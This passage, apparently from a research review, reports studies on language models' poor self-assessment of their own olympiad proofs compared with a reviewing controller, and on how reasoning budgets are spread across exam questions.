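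Even after finishing an answer, a model may judge its quality poorly. Dahal and colleagues asked each worker to rate its confidence in its own answer. When comparing a correct and an incorrect olympiad proof by Gemini 3.1 Pro, these ratings favored the correct one only 55 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. The controller, which used the same model to review the proofs, favored the correct one 88 percent of the time. The gap between the two methods was smaller for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

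Judging reasoning already written thus seems easier than predicting how it will go, which suggests spending a few hundred tokens on each question before deciding which to finish. The models in Fan and colleagues' exams were free to do this but mostly did not. Models using ROI-Reasoning can't, because they can't return to a problem they have skipped, and Zhao and colleagues list the lack of a brief first look among their method's limitations.
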